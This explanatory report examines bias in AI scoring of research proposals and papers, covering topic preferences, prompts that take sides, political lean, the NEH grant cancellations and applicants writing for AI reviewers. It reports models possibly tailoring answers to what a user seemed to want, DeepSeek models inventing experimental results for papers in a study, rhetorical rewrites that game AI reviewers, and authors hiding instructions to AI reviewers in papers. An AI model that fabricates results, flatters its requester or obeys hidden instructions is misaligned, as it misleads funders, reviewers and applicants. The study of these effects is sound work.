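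| Word | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| we | 55.5% | 39.1% |
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| mice | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| genome | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to research on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to research on patients, students and surveys. Gemma 3 27B's results were broadly similar.

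GPT-OSS-120B gave articles in *Viruses* an average score of 2.69 and those in *Medicina*, a general medical journal, 2.21. Some journals may publish better work, but the pattern also appeared within journals. The word "mice" was associated with higher scores in four of the 15 journals, and "patients" with lower scores in six.

Some of these differences may reflect real quality. "Retrospective", "pilot" and "single-center" were also associated with lower scores in several journals, and describe designs that usually provide weaker evidence. "Qualitative" and "interviews" were associated with higher scores in one journal each, so GPT-OSS-120B did not mark down all research that involves asking people questions.

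The strongest association was with a stylistic choice, the use of the word "we", which was linked to higher scores in 11 journals. "We" may be more common in fields or teams that do better research, but an author can add it without improving the research.

Human experts have similar preferences. Thelwall cites an earlier analysis of 122,331 articles from the UK's 2021 assessment, in which articles written in a first-person style tended to get higher expert scores, while education and qualitative research seemed to get lower ones. He had no expert scores for the MDPI articles, so it is unclear whether the models were biased against surveys or scored them as experts would have.

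### What a comparison of two models can prove

Comparing two models partly gets around the lack of expert scores. Suppose the correct scores for virus research are on average q stars above those for survey research. One model shows a gap of q + a and another a gap of q + b, where a and b are their biases. The difference between the two gaps is

(q + a) - (q + b) = a - b

The unknown q cancels out. If the result isn't zero, at least one of the models is biased, although the calculation can't show which.

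Thelwall found that GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively higher scores to virus research, and Gemma 3 27B to machine learning and randomised trials. These differences may arise partly because the models' scores vary by different amounts. GPT-OSS-120B's journal averages covered a range of 0.48 stars and Gemma's 0.38, so a topic that both models rate highly will seem to be favoured more by GPT-OSS-120B. But this can't explain every difference, because "gut" was the 140th most strongly associated word with high scores from Gemma and was not among GPT-OSS-120B's first 1,000.

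Articles that mentioned patients tended to do relatively worse when Gemma read the full text instead of the abstract, while articles about soil and crops did relatively better. A funder that gives a model only the summaries of proposals might therefore favour different topics from one that gives it the full texts.

Both models are small enough that a funder could run them itself. Thelwall notes that larger models seem to differ less from one another, so they may be less biased. But they could instead agree because they share a bias.

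If such preferences affected funding, he expects a shift from survey research towards virus research, and some researchers might change topic to suit the model. Individual experts have biases too, but a funder normally uses many experts whose biases differ, whereas a single model would apply the same preference to every application.

### Why a gap between models and experts is hard to interpret

Some studies do compare models' scores with human judgements. Thelwall describes earlier work on clinical medicine in which GPT-4o mini, relative to expert scores, favoured theoretical biology, such as genetics, over studies of patients. One possible reason is that genetics papers tend to state what is original about them, while clinical studies are often deliberately cautious and their value lies in reliable methods and benefits to patients. The comparison is rough because the "expert scores" were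 averages for the authors' departments.

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-5-mini's reviews of 1,441 machine-learning papers with human reviews. GPT-5-mini put more emphasis than the human reviewers on empirical rigour and technical implementation, and less on clear presentation and the novelty of the study design. A model with these priorities might prefer a thoroughly tested small improvement to a bold idea with few experiments. That would be almost the opposite of GPT-4o mini's apparent preference in medicine, so a finding about one model and field may not apply to another.

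Such comparisons treat the human judgements as the standard, which is a problem in fields where schools of thought disagree about what good work is. Suppose survey researchers give a survey study a 5 and an interview study a 3, interview researchers do the reverse, and a model gives both studies a 4.

| Panel of ten | Survey study's average | Interview study's average | What the model seems to favour |
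|---|---|---|---|
| 7 survey researchers, 3 interview researchers | 4.4 | 3.6 | Interviews, by 0.8 |
| 5 of each | 4.0 | 4.0 | Neither |
| 3 survey researchers, 7 interview researchers | 3.6 | 4.4 | Surveys, by 0.8 |

The model's scores are the same in every row, and only the panel's members change. A gap between the model's scores and the experts' scores therefore can't show which set is biased.

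A funder that chooses equal numbers of panellists from each school of thought is also deciding how much weight each school deserves. Some panels make such decisions openly. Thelwall and colleagues mention in their UKRI study that a panel might fund equal numbers of qualitative and quantitative proposals for the good of the field. A model that scores one proposal at a time cannot balance awards this way, because it has no information about what else the funder is supporting.

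### Prompts that take sides

Researchers can more easily show that a prompt causes bias, because they can change the prompt and leave the articles as they are. Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025) did this with GPT-4o mini and articles from rival paradigms in sociology, in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?* A paradigm is a shared set of beliefs about what to study and what counts as evidence. Positivists, for example, think science can measure social facts objectively, while interpretivists think no neutral standpoint exists.

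The first experiment used 1,490 articles from eight pairs of rival paradigms. GPT-4o mini scored each article's title and abstract five times under each of five prompts. One prompt was neutral. The others told the model to follow the article's own paradigm or its rival, with or without an instruction to oppose the other side. For 14 of the 16 paradigms, scores were lowest when the model was told to follow the rival paradigm and oppose the article's own. Telling the model to follow the article's own paradigm raised scores only slightly above the neutral prompt's, and by less than telling it to follow the rival paradigm lowered them.

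A weakness of this experiment is that ChatGPT chose the paradigms and wrote the searches that found the articles. When one of the researchers checked a sample, only 66% belonged to the intended paradigm.

For the second experiment, the researchers revised five of the pairs and wrote more precise searches, which raised the figure to 87%. They used 3,940 articles and subtler prompts, which described beliefs without naming a paradigm and told the model to "attach less value" to the rival belief. In seven of the ten paradigms, articles again scored lowest when the prompt took the rival side. The largest drop was for interpretivist articles when the prompt expressed positivist beliefs. Marxist and materialist feminist articles did not score lower when the prompt took the rival side.

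With the neutral prompt, based on the UK assessment's guidelines, GPT-4o mini gave similar scores to both members of most rival pairs in the first experiment. The study, which covered one model and one field, therefore shows that a prompt can create a bias in GPT-4o mini, but not that the model has a bias of its own.

The written assessments did not reveal the bias. The researchers found none that justified a low score by saying the article belonged to the wrong paradigm. An applicant would see ordinary criticisms and have no reason to suspect the prompt.

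A funder could accidentally lead a model to devalue interpretivist research, even though it is unlikely to ask for this. If a prompt defines "rigour" only as reproducible results and minimal subjectivity, it favours positivist research over interpretivist research, where rigour can mean a coherent interpretation and researchers who reflect on their own influence. Telling the model to act as a "methodological sceptic" carries a similar risk, because the instruction doesn't specify which methods to be sceptical about.

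The researchers suggest that the training text could also favour a paradigm whose followers often criticise their rivals online, because models learn from the criticism.

### Political lean

A language model's political bias could affect its scores for research on subjects such as migration, gender or climate policy. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) cites many studies that found a mild to strong left-wing lean in most leading models.

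Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires written for people, or from statements that websites use to match voters with parties. Hagendorff considers many of these studies poor, because their results can be unreliable or impossible to replicate, and a model's position can change with the topic or the wording of the question. He still finds the evidence for the lean convincing because so many studies report the same result. However, a model that has to choose between "agree" and "disagree" may behave quite differently when it reviews a proposal.

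A few of the studies used tasks closer to reviewing. In one, models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. This could reflect bias or a real difference in the outlets' accuracy. Judging a news outlet's credibility is also quite different from judging a study's methods. Several of the studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

The leftward lean seems to come mainly from the developer's tuning rather than from the training text. Companies tune their models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff argues that this inevitably moves them to the left, because avoiding harm and discrimination are progressive priorities and some right-wing positions, such as denying climate change, conflict with the evidence. Tuning puts much less weight on values such as loyalty, authority and tradition, which matter more to conservatives. He therefore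 regards the lean as a predictable result of good tuning and opposes attempts to remove it.

This argument is strongest for settled facts. A model should mark down a proposal that assumes the climate isn't changing. But many political disputes in research concern open questions, such as how much a higher minimum wage affects employment, and honesty doesn't require a reviewer to prefer either answer. Hagendorff also relies on average differences between left-wing and right-wing people and governments, but these can't show which side is right about a particular study.

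Developers can also change a model's political lean on purpose. Meta has acknowledged that leading models historically leaned left and says it aims to remove bias from its Llama models. xAI has promoted Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. A funder that switches models may therefore change the political lean of its scores without intending to.

### Reversing the conclusion

Researchers could test for political bias in reviewing most directly by keeping a study's sample and analysis the same and reversing its conclusion. One copy might report that immigration lowered local wages and the other that it raised them. For a grant proposal, researchers would reverse the hypothesis.

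A difference in scores alone would not prove political bias. If most earlier studies found that wages rose, a careful reviewer might reasonably doubt a study that found the opposite. The test therefore needs some topics where the left-wing result is expected and others where it is surprising.

Suppose the left-wing version scores 0.3 points higher when it is the expected result and 0.1 points higher when it is the surprising one. If p is the preference for left-wing results and s the preference for expected ones, then

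p + s = 0.3 and p - s = 0.1

so p = 0.2 and s = 0.1. This assumes that both preferences are equally strong across topics, so the test would need many topics. Asking the model to score only the methods would make the result clearer still, because the methods are identical in both versions. Researchers could also plant the same flaw in both and check whether the model notices it more often when the conclusion is right-wing.

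### When the research concerns the model's developer

The company that develops a model may gain or lose from the research the model judges. The review system at the 2026 AAAI conference ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and AI papers often test OpenAI's products or those of its competitors. A human reviewer who worked for OpenAI would normally have to declare an interest in such a paper.

A model has no financial stake in its developer, but it could still favour the developer, which chooses its training text and tuning. This could happen unintentionally, for example if the training text contained a lot of the company's own material. A funder could check for this by taking a proposal to look for security flaws in the company's models, changing only the company's name, and comparing the model's evaluations of the two versions.

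Thelwall's results include some indirect evidence on whether models favour research about AI, as distinct from text written by AI. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, scored machine-learning articles relatively higher than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did. He suggests that Google may have trained Gemma on more technical documents, or that the newer GPT-OSS-120B may treat older machine-learning methods as outdated. Either explanation would attribute the difference to the models' familiarity with the field rather than to a bias in favour of AI. GPT-OSS-120B also gave machine-learning studies in the journal *Cancers* lower scores than more theoretical research, so it did not favour AI research there.

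### The US humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, chose which grants to cut. Neither had ever run a grant programme or assessed humanities research.

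According to the judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, NEH staff had already rated each grant's connection with DEI as low, medium, high or not applicable (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Fox then looked for more grants to terminate among those marked "not applicable".

Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications.

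In Fox's review, ChatGPT classed as DEI a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, a project to recover ancient Jewish writings, and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. It also classed a project to digitise books with movable flaps as DEI, on the grounds that the project promoted inclusivity in digitisation.

The instructions made the result one-sided in two ways. "Relate at all" is so broad that even a careful reader could have said yes to many projects in history or literature. And because Fox was checking grants that the staff had cleared, ChatGPT's answers could only add grants to the list, not remove them. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have fitted its answers to what Fox seemed to want. That is plausible, but to test it, someone would have to ask about the same grants with a neutral prompt.

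ChatGPT probably influenced the outcome less than these examples imply, because many grants would have been cancelled even if it had found no connection with DEI. Before meeting the NEH's leaders, Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and made a list called "Craziest Grants". About 1,477 grants ended up on the lists for cancellation, and only about 40 awarded under President Biden survived. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose explanation showed no connection with DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

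The government argued that the terminations were a lawful way to carry out the president's priorities and reduce spending, and that McDonald had made the final decisions. It also argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint, as Collins (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

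McMahon rejected these arguments on 7 May 2026. She ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She permanently barred the government from carrying them out. She wrote that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". When Collins's report appeared the next day, it was not clear whether the government would appeal.

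In the ruling, McMahon accepted that a new administration may pursue lawful funding priorities, but not that it may suppress ideas it dislikes. The NEH's governing law also lists the culture of minority and tribal communities among the subjects the agency may support, so Fox's prompt penalised some grants for covering subjects that Congress had specifically included.

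## What happens when applicants write for the machine?

A language model's preference for the word "we" or for a confident tone does limited harm while applicants don't know about it. Once high scores bring money, applicants have a reason to find out what raises them. Some of the resulting changes improve the proposal, such as adding a forgotten timeline. Others raise the score without improving the research, which makes the score a worse guide to quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

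Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that a single rewrite can raise scores from several models, whereas a trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next. Applicants can also test a draft on a model as often as they like before the deadline, which they can't do with a panel.

Suppose a funder supports the 10% of proposals that a model scores highest, and the scores have a correlation of 0.50 with quality. Half of the applicants, whose proposals are no better than the rest, rewrite them in a way that adds half a standard deviation to their scores. The variance of the scores grows from 1 to 1 + 0.5²/4 = 1.06, so the correlation with quality falls only to 0.50/√1.06 = 0.49. But if each group's scores follow a bell curve, about 14% of the rewriters win a grant, compared with 6% of the others, so the rewriters get 71%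 of the grants. A funder that monitored only the correlation would hardly notice. If everyone else then copies the rewriters, the advantage disappears, but every applicant needs a rewrite to keep up.

### Rewording without changing the science

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, at a cost of about $0.25 per rewrite. The rewriting model received the paper and an AI review of it, ran no new experiments and worked without human checks. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed the new versions. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

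Most of the changes were stylistic. Cautious words, such as "may" and "suggests", became more common, as did emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust". The more substantial edits mostly added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so some papers may have gained points while becoming less accurate. The abstracts and introductions also became 6.5% more similar to one another.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of rewording change AI reviewers' scores. The researchers chose 120 ICLR papers across the full range of human ratings and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each paper in six ways, each in two opposite directions, such as stressing the paper's novelty or playing it down. Five models (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) reviewed the rewritten papers. The table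 shows the average change in the overall score, in points.

| What the rewrite changed | Stronger version | Weaker or plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | -0.30 |
| Confidence of the claims to novelty | +0.19 | -0.35 |
| Breadth of the conclusions | +0.14 | -0.29 |
| Signposting of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of the technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
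| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference. Modest claims about novelty lost more points than bold claims gained, which could hurt applicants in fields where authors are deliberately cautious, such as clinical medicine.

The effects varied widely between reviewing models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the weaker and plainer versions about a third of a point lower on average, while GPT-5.5's scores for them hardly changed. Making all six improvements at once raised scores substantially when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but almost not at all when GPT-5.5 did. A stricter review prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points but didn't consistently make them less sensitive to rewording.

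After rewriting, low initial scores tended to rise and high ones tended to fall. Chance explains part of this, because an unusually low score is likely to be higher the next time anyway. Comparing opposite versions of the same paper avoids this problem. However, the rewriters could change tables and the presentation of results, and the automatic checks covered only items such as citations, figures and code, so some rewrites may have changed the content slightly.

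Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid and punish with rejection.

### Do models prefer work written by AI?

The easiest way to write for a model may be to have another model write for you. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference to see how such papers would fare. They had DeepSeek models write one paper on the same topic as each of 100 human-written ICLR papers. In a later version of the study, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed both sets on a ten-point scale, with 6 as the mark for acceptance.

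| Reviewer | Average, human papers | Average, AI papers | Accepted, human papers | Accepted, AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The DeepSeek models made up the results in the AI papers because running real experiments would have cost too much. The researchers limited the invented improvements to the size of those in the matching human paper. So all three reviewers gave higher average scores to papers whose experiments had never taken place. A human reviewer might also have missed this, since the papers looked like ordinary ones.

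To check the scores against human opinion, the researchers asked 13 people with graduate training in computer science to compare 15 of the pairs without knowing who had written which paper. Of the 30 judgements, two per pair, 17 favoured the human paper, 10 favoured the AI paper and three were ties. This is weak evidence of bias in the scores, because the sample is small and the researchers had picked the 15 pairs in which the scores favoured the AI paper most. Even an unbiased but noisy reviewer would often be wrong about such extreme cases.

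The researchers then revised the low-scoring papers in response to the AI reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds. Scores generally rose, and some of the improvement was real. The revisions addressed 81 of the 174 criticisms that could be addressed by changing the text. Writing for the machine can therefore improve a paper when the machine's criticisms are sound.

The human-written papers that still scored low after six rounds were mostly about the limitations of AI, such as audits for bias or studies of how models fail. ICLR had accepted several of them. The researchers paired papers on limitations with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human score. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the papers on limitations 0.48 points lower, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.31 points lower. The researchers suspect that training models to give positive responses makes them undervalue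 work that dwells on harms and failures. An applicant who noticed this could present an audit as a new method or, worse, drop the audit altogether.

### Proposals by physicists and by models

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues tested the preference on research plans in *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, a study led from the Kavli IPMU, a physics institute at the University of Tokyo. Experts devised eight projects. For each project, a researcher working on the topic and mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote a one-page plan. Four senior physicists and two newer models scored the 32 plans from 1 to 5, with the authorship hidden.

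| Reviewer | Human-written plans | AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

People and models gave the human-written plans nearly the same scores and disagreed only about the AI-written ones. The models scored the AI-written plans about 0.9 points higher than the human-written ones. This gap is large because the models' scores for the eight human-written plans had a standard deviation of only 0.5 to 0.6. A ranking by the models' scores would put most of the AI-written plans above most of the human-written ones.

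Both models also correctly identified every plan as human- or AI-written, while the physicists were right about three quarters of the time. But recognising AI text can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised only 67% of the AI-written plans and still scored them half a point higher than the human-written ones. The models didn't favour their own company's work either, since both gave ChatGPT's plans the highest average.

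The scoring criteria may explain the gap better. It was more than a point for clarity and for planning resources and tools, but about 0.6 to 0.7 for methods and feasibility. The criteria reward plans that list the necessary data and software and address risks. The AI-written plans had long lists of tools and a standard step for managing risk. A model that applies the criteria literally would give these plans high marks, though a physicist might dismiss the same passages as padding.

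The study is small, and the physicists often disagreed with one another. They were also among the paper's authors and weren't necessarily specialists in each topic. They preferred the human-written plan for five of the eight projects, while the models preferred the AI-written plans for all eight. Because all the plans for a project started from the same expert's idea, the result doesn't show whether models prefer AI-generated ideas.

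### Differences in quality as an explanation

Data from real conferences seem at first to show the same preference. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. It used vocabulary to estimate how much of each text came from a language model, and classed texts with a share above 15% as AI-assisted. The average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 were as follows.

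| | Human-written review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

The extra 0.38 points that AI-assisted reviews appear to give AI-assisted papers may reflect those reviews' leniency towards weak papers in general. AI-assisted papers were more often weak, making up 6.2% of the papers that a separate human reviewer had rated 3 or lower and 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher.

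Leniency towards weak papers can look like favouritism towards AI-assisted ones. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add 0.5 points to every weak paper and nothing to good ones, whether or not the papers were written with AI. If 60% of AI-assisted papers and 30% of the others are weak, AI-assisted papers gain 0.30 points on average and the others gain 0.15.

Sharma and colleagues checked this by comparing the two kinds of review on each of 10,945 papers that had received both. The extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers shrank to 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared among accepted papers. One analysis still found it among papers of middling quality, so the question isn't completely settled.

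They also had GPT-4o write complete reviews with no human involved. It gave almost every paper a 6 or 7, which again helped weak papers most. Its scores were higher than human reviewers' scores by 2.2 points for AI-assisted ICLR papers and 1.6 points for the others, but there was no such difference among accepted papers.

Leniency towards weak work explains the conference data well, but it can't explain the two experiments, because it narrows the gap between a weak paper and a good one without putting the weak one ahead. In the conference data, AI-assisted reviewers still rated AI-assisted papers lower than human-written papers (4.78 and 5.37). In LLM-REVal and the physics study, the AI-written work came out ahead, even though the physicists had rated the two kinds of plan equally.

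The texts also differ, because Sharma and colleagues studied papers by people who had used some AI, and reviews that a person had at least submitted, whereas in the experiments AI wrote whole papers or plans and did all the reviewing. LLM-REVal also found that the average score of human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a model had polished 40% of their text, which suggests that wording alone can account for part of the preference.

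### AI-assisted proposals at the NSF and NIH

Applicants already use language models widely, and this may be changing what they propose. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the NIH between 2021 and 2025. According to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), they used 5,700 confidential proposals from two large universities, including rejected ones, and 131,000 public awards.

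They estimated AI use from the words in each abstract. To measure how distinctive a project was, they converted its abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated its average distance from the abstracts of all projects the same agency had funded the year before. They compared projects by the same researcher so that lasting differences between researchers would not affect the result.

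Projects with more AI use were less distinctive. An increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. The same increase was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but with no significant difference at the NSF. NIH grants with more AI use also led to about 5% more publications in the first year or two, but the number of highly cited publications was not significantly higher.

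Similar wording doesn't seem to fully explain the loss of distinctiveness. When the researchers had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the measure hardly changed. AI may have steered applicants towards familiar ideas, but researchers may also use it more for their routine projects. The magazine's headline that language models "reduce originality" goes further than the study, which presents only correlations. Proposals that resemble recent awards are also not necessarily less valuable.

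The NIH forbids its reviewers to use generative AI, so the higher success rate of AI-assisted proposals there presumably reflects human judgement. A filter trained on a funder's past decisions, like the one at "la Caixa", could more directly reward proposals for resembling earlier winners.

### How writing and reviewing could reinforce each other

As applicants adapt to reviewers, reviewers may also adapt to the large number of applications. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this cycle mathematically for scientific publishing. In the model, authors choose between research designed to win acceptance and exploratory research, which takes more resources and has less certain rewards. Reviewers choose between careful checking and superficial review, which relies on easily observed signs of quality such as polish or an automated score. People and AI systems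 can do either kind of research and either kind of review.

An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the work, with acceptance worth 1. The researchers chose these numbers as an illustration:

| | Careful review | Superficial review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented research | 0.45 - 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 - 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory research | 0.65 - 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 - 0.2 = 0.25 |

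Exploratory research pays 0.1 more when all reviews are careful and 0.3 less when all are superficial. If y is the share of superficial reviews, the advantage of acceptance-oriented research is

-0.1 + 0.4y

which becomes positive once y exceeds 25%. Authors therefore start to switch while most reviews are still careful.

For reviewers, superficial review saves time, and the saving grows with the workload. The mathematical model assumes that acceptance-oriented authors add to that workload because they produce more papers or papers that are harder to check. If x is their share of all authors, the advantage of superficial review is

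-0.2 + 0.4x

which becomes positive once x exceeds 50%.

The more rewarding choice then becomes more common. If x and y both start below these thresholds, everyone ends up doing exploratory research and careful review. If both start above them, everyone ends up at the opposite extreme, and no single author or reviewer gains by changing back. If only one starts above its threshold, the outcome depends on the starting values and on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster.

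Journals and conferences accept 65% of submissions in either outcome, so publication counts would not reveal a problem. But if an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 and an exploratory one 1, the value of accepted work per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39, a loss of 40%. If the acceptance-oriented paper were worth 1.2, the value would rise to 0.78. The conclusion that science loses therefore depends on the assumed values of the two kinds of paper, which do not affect how people behave.

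Two variations are especially relevant to funders, who receive a growing number of applications but have limited budgets. In the first, acceptance-oriented authors produce twice as many papers. Even if every review is careful, they earn 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, while exploratory authors earn 0.45, so careful review alone can't prevent the switch.

The second version has room for only 0.3 acceptances per submission. If everyone does exploratory research, the chance of acceptance falls from 0.65 to 0.30 and the payoff falls to 0.10. An author who switches to acceptance-oriented research has a 0.21 chance of acceptance but a payoff of 0.11, because the lower cost now outweighs the lower chance. With careful review, the share of acceptance-oriented authors settles at 25%. However, this version cuts all chances of acceptance in the same proportion, whereas a funder would try to pick the best proposals.

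### Which assumptions have researchers measured?

Liu and colleagues make clear that none of the numbers in the calculations comes from data. Some of the assumptions behind the numbers have partial support.

| Assumption | Closest evidence | What researchers still need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial review makes exploratory research less rewarding | Rewording raises AI scores, and GPT-4o seems to undervalue novelty | How both kinds of research fare under both kinds of review |
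| Acceptance-oriented work leads reviewers to check less | Submissions are growing, and many reviewers use AI | Whether a heavier workload causes reviewers to check less |
| Acceptance-oriented work is worth less | AI-assisted proposals are less distinctive | The value of the work, judged independently of reviews and citations |

For evidence on novelty, Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals. People were more likely to select the proposals they had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not. That supports the first assumption for one older model, although human reviewers in other studies have also marked down highly novel proposals.

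The second assumption is the least certain. At the 2026 ICML conference, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the stricter of two AI policies admitted using a language model. They may have used it to save time or to check papers more thoroughly, and the survey can't show whether their workload was the reason. If AI made checking much less work, more applications might not lead to superficial reviews, and this part of the cycle would stop.

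A funder that uses a language model for all its scoring sets the value of y itself, so the process can start without overworked reviewers. If the model judges superficially, y goes straight to 1, and only the applicants still have to adapt. To check whether they are adapting, the funder could have experts score a random sample of proposals each year without seeing the model's scores. If the model's scores rose from year to year while the experts' scores stayed the same, applicants would probably be learning to write for the model.

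## Can pooling several models or experts cancel the errors?

Pooling combines the judgements of several models, several people, or both into one. It reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, such as one reviewer's harshness or random variation in one model's scores. But if all the judges undervalue the same proposal, the pooled judgement undervalues it too.

### How shared errors limit an average

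Suppose n judges score the same proposal. Each judge's error has a variance of s², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c. Adding up the errors gives n variances of s² and n(n - 1) covariances of c × s². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average error:

s² × (c + (1 - c)/n)

A larger panel reduces only the second term. The table shows the standard deviation of the average error for s = 1.

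| Error correlation | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 20 judges | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 |
| c = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| c = 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

If a single judge's error is 1, averaging five judges with independent errors reduces it to 0.45. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five judges reduces it only to 0.82, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.77. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that errors are uncorrelated, so it overstates the benefit of a panel whose members make the same mistakes.

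The calculation covers errors that make scores too high for some proposals and too low for others. A shared bias, such as a distrust of interview studies, adds to these errors, and pooling does not reduce it.

### Why agreement doesn't prove shared errors

Two judges may give similar scores because both are right. If V is the variance in quality and E is the variance of each judge's errors, the correlation between their scores is

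r = (V + c × E) / (V + E)

When V and E are equal and the errors are independent, r is 0.5. It is also 0.5 when the scores contain no information about quality (V = 0) and c is 0.5. A funder that knew only how well two models agreed could not tell these cases apart.

Comparing models with experts can help show whether the models share errors. In Sandström and Thelwall's study of Swedish fellowship applications, the small and medium-sized models' scores correlated at 0.34 with one another and 0.22 with the experts' scores, while the expert panels' scores correlated at 0.62 with one another. If all the errors were independent, the models' and experts' scores would have correlated at about √(0.34 × 0.62) = 0.46. Even the lowest plausible figure for the panels, 0.32, would give 0.33, which is still above the observed 0.22. So either the models shared errors, or the experts shared something that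 the models lacked. Both are plausible, because the experts knew the applicants' records and the models had only the text.

The same figures show how little pooling these models could achieve. The average of k such models should correlate with the experts' scores at

0.22 × √(k / (1 + (k - 1) × 0.34))

which is 0.33 for six models and can never exceed 0.38. Gemma 3 27B reached 0.33 by itself when it read only titles and summaries. Averaging across the models did seem to raise the correlation, but the gain was small and not statistically significant.

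### How alike are AI judges?

Different companies' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

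They also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, a task closer to reviewing. They defined a model's error as its rating minus a human's. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

That figure is probably too high, because both models' measured errors include the human's mistakes. If the human's errors vary as much as the models' do, even models with independent errors would show a correlation of 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.65 would then correspond to a true error correlation of 0.3, and by the table above, a panel of five would reduce the error to 0.66 instead of 0.82.

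Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies, released in 2024 and 2025, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority answer served as the correct one. The study converts the average error correlation, 0.39, into a number of independent judges:

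n / (1 + (n - 1) × c) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

An average of nine such judges is about as precise as an average of 2.2 independent ones, according to a rearrangement of the variance formula. On three other tasks, the equivalent number of independent judges was between 2.0 and 2.5. Averaging ten human labels was about as precise as averaging 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

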